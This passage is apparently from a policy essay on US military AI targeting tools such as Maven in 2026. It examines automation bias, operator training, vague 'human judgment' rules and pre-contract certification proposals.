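The example shows that if a tool multiplies the number of targets by ten and the staff stays the same size, each reviewer has to work ten times as fast or check less. It can't show how much attention any real target received, because the number of analysts is invented and planners may have vetted many of the first day's targets long before the war.

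Training can help people use the time better. With 1,000 targets, the 20 analysts could spend five minutes on each of 900 easy ones and still have 75 minutes for each of the other 100. But they would need to recognise the difficult ones quickly, from cues such as old images or a school nearby. Exercises should run at the pace of a real operation, because an analyst who catches most errors in half an hour may catch few in five minutes. Trainers could increase the pace until performance drops, and commanders could set a limit below that point. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a limit of this kind, with the speed and scale of these systems kept "within the cognitive capacities of users".

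Checking also does not help if commanders ignore the result. Just Security discusses the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, during the same period. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and recent reporting indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If that reporting is right, better training for analysts would not have prevented the strike.

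### The military case for speed

In May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, presented the official case for these tools to Congress. He wrote in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Before Maven, analysts often spent 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny signs of a threat.

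People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, so a tool that finds candidates for a rested analyst to examine could improve accuracy as well as speed. Speed can also save lives if it lets a force destroy a missile launcher before the launcher fires. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants tighter rules but accepts that faster decisions give an army an advantage, and that some weapons need to work when an enemy has cut their communications.

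Stanley's figures, such as the count of 13,000 targets, measure output. His statement gives no error rate for Maven or for the people who use it, so readers can't tell how many of those targets were the right ones. Without an error rate, he is too confident in writing that the question is no longer whether this kind of warfare works but how to extend it to over three million users.

Commanders also often have more control over deadlines in targeting than in air defence. A Patriot crew has only seconds to respond to a missile in flight, while a target such as a warehouse will usually still be there tomorrow. If a tool saves analysts 100 hours of searching, the commander can use those hours to strike more targets or to check each one more carefully.

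### What the rules require of operators

Directive 3000.09 says that training "applicable to the system in question will be established" and that a weapon's controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators". It also repeats the Pentagon's principle that relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". These passages require the armed services to train people but don't specify how skilled they must become.

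The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so a tool that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it, even if a strike follows within minutes. In 2026, the House version of the annual defence bill would have closed this gap by extending the policy to tools for planning and choosing targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another. An AI tool may weigh the same factors, but its users can hardly see how.

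The Senate version went further on training. Just Security reports that it would require operators to be trained in proficiency and in how to question, override or disengage a military AI system's outputs. A separate Senate bill would make the Pentagon study how AI affects its people's skills, including whether they retain them. But Just Security found that the Senate proposals did not describe what effective training should involve or how it should deal with automation bias. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill, which may differ from both versions.

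American policy centres on a requirement that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023) noted that the Pentagon kept this phrase when it revised the directive, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon again did not explain it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that, contrary to common belief, the policy had never required a "human in the loop". Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

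An operator who contributes nothing can satisfy a vaguely worded rule on human control. For example, an officer might complete a two-hour course, then receive 600 recommendations in a ten-hour shift, with a minute for each, and approve them all. She has had training, made every final decision and had a button to stop the process at any time, so her superiors could describe this as "positive human control" or "meaningful human control" without contradicting either phrase. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) aims to ensure that humans make the final decision to use lethal force. On its own, that standard would not rule out the officer's routine approvals.

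The Senate version of the defence bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" more precisely, as the ability to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force, ensure that it is legal, and understand the weapon's operational context. This definition includes understanding, but someone still has to decide how to measure it. Another Senate bill would permit some autonomous weapons only if their error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators. That standard is measurable, but it applies to the machine alone, so meeting it wouldn't show how well a person and the machine perform together.

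A rule could, for example, require users to catch at least 60% of planted errors at the pace of a real operation while rejecting no more than 1% of sound recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation would fail. The right thresholds would depend on the weapon and on the harm that each kind of mistake could do.

Kahn argues that the vague phrase "appropriate levels" has to cover every kind of system that might use AI, which is a reasonable defence. An interceptor facing a salvo of missiles needs less human deliberation than a strike on a building, and a flexible principle does little harm if the rules for each system are specific. Kahn also notes that automation bias appears in two international texts, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and the draft that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons is negotiating. Governments evidently recognise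 the problem, but the fact that physicians still followed bad advice after 20 hours of AI training suggests that solving it is harder.

### Training in 2025 and 2026

Stanley told Congress that Maven had over 50,000 users. He also reported a fourfold increase in users during the Iran campaign. If he meant Maven users, about three-quarters of them were new.

His statement doesn't specify how many of them had learned to check its recommendations, or what a course for them contains. It does report that more than 30,000 of the over 1.2 million users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for commercial AI models, had received training, or about 2.5%. This is weak evidence about Maven training, because GenAI.mil handles tasks such as searching legal texts, which require less preparation than approving a strike.

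There are some signs of practice with simulators. In the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Adam Ropelewski urges the Army to make AI training a priority, and cites an Army account of an exercise in which contracting staff used a simulation of Maven. Those staff buy supplies, so the exercise is not evidence about targeting training. Stanley mentions a new simulation project, Ender's Foundry, which is meant to improve how people and machines work together and to develop new tactics. It could be a good place to practise handling wrong recommendations, but he doesn't say whether it includes them.

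In 2018, Congress told the Pentagon to create a centre to develop training and doctrine for protecting civilians. Such a centre could give analysts the subject knowledge they need to recognise signs of civilian life that a targeting tool has missed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that President Trump's second administration sought to close the centre but needed Congress to change the law.

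Critics raised their concerns at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, in Washington on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

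The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, had already said that humans make the final decisions on strikes. He and Mysyshyn could both be right, because a person can make the final decision without being able to make it well. The Pentagon would have to publish how often its staff reject recommendations, and how often they are right to do so, to settle whether they can make these decisions well. None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how Pentagon staff train.

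The US Air Force is developing semi-autonomous uncrewed aircraft, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to work with human operators. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that simulations and exercises were the next step in building operators' trust in the aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

Simulation is a sensible way to build trust, but pilots also need to see the uncrewed aircraft fail in many different ways, as the spacecraft experiment suggests, and to practise with it while flying their own.

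### Certifying the software before buying it

Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks opacity should be fixed in a system's design rather than through operator training. Its April 2026 proposal calls brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack "upstream design problems, not operator problems". Developers choose the training data and test conditions before a system reaches its users, so the group wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to show that a system is robust, explainable and open to oversight. They would also have to supply a "model card", a standard document that lists the training data and their gaps, the conditions in which the system works, its known failures, and the uses for which it is unsuitable.

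The group is right that no course can make an opaque program transparent, but users will still need training because a certified program will sometimes be wrong. A model card would also improve that training. If the card shows that accuracy falls in snow, trainers know to look for hard cases there and users know to slow down. The card would need revising after every significant update to the program, and it could list only known failures.

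Certification would also take time. Stanley says his office has cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days, and he blames the Pentagon's older methods for delivering tools that were already obsolete when they arrived. He credits Maven's success partly to engineers who worked alongside its users and kept changing it. A demanding test before any contract could keep out developers who need access to military data and users to make their system good enough to pass. A better compromise would probably be to award limited contracts for trials and require full certification before anyone uses the system in combat.

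The group also proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. It cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers, which suggests that people need about three seconds to form a basic picture of a situation and that extra time helps less after about seven. Judging a suspicious track or a building takes longer than judging traffic. The group acknowledges that five seconds doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight. If Congress applied the same minimum to targeting recommendations, one officer could lawfully approve 720 an hour.
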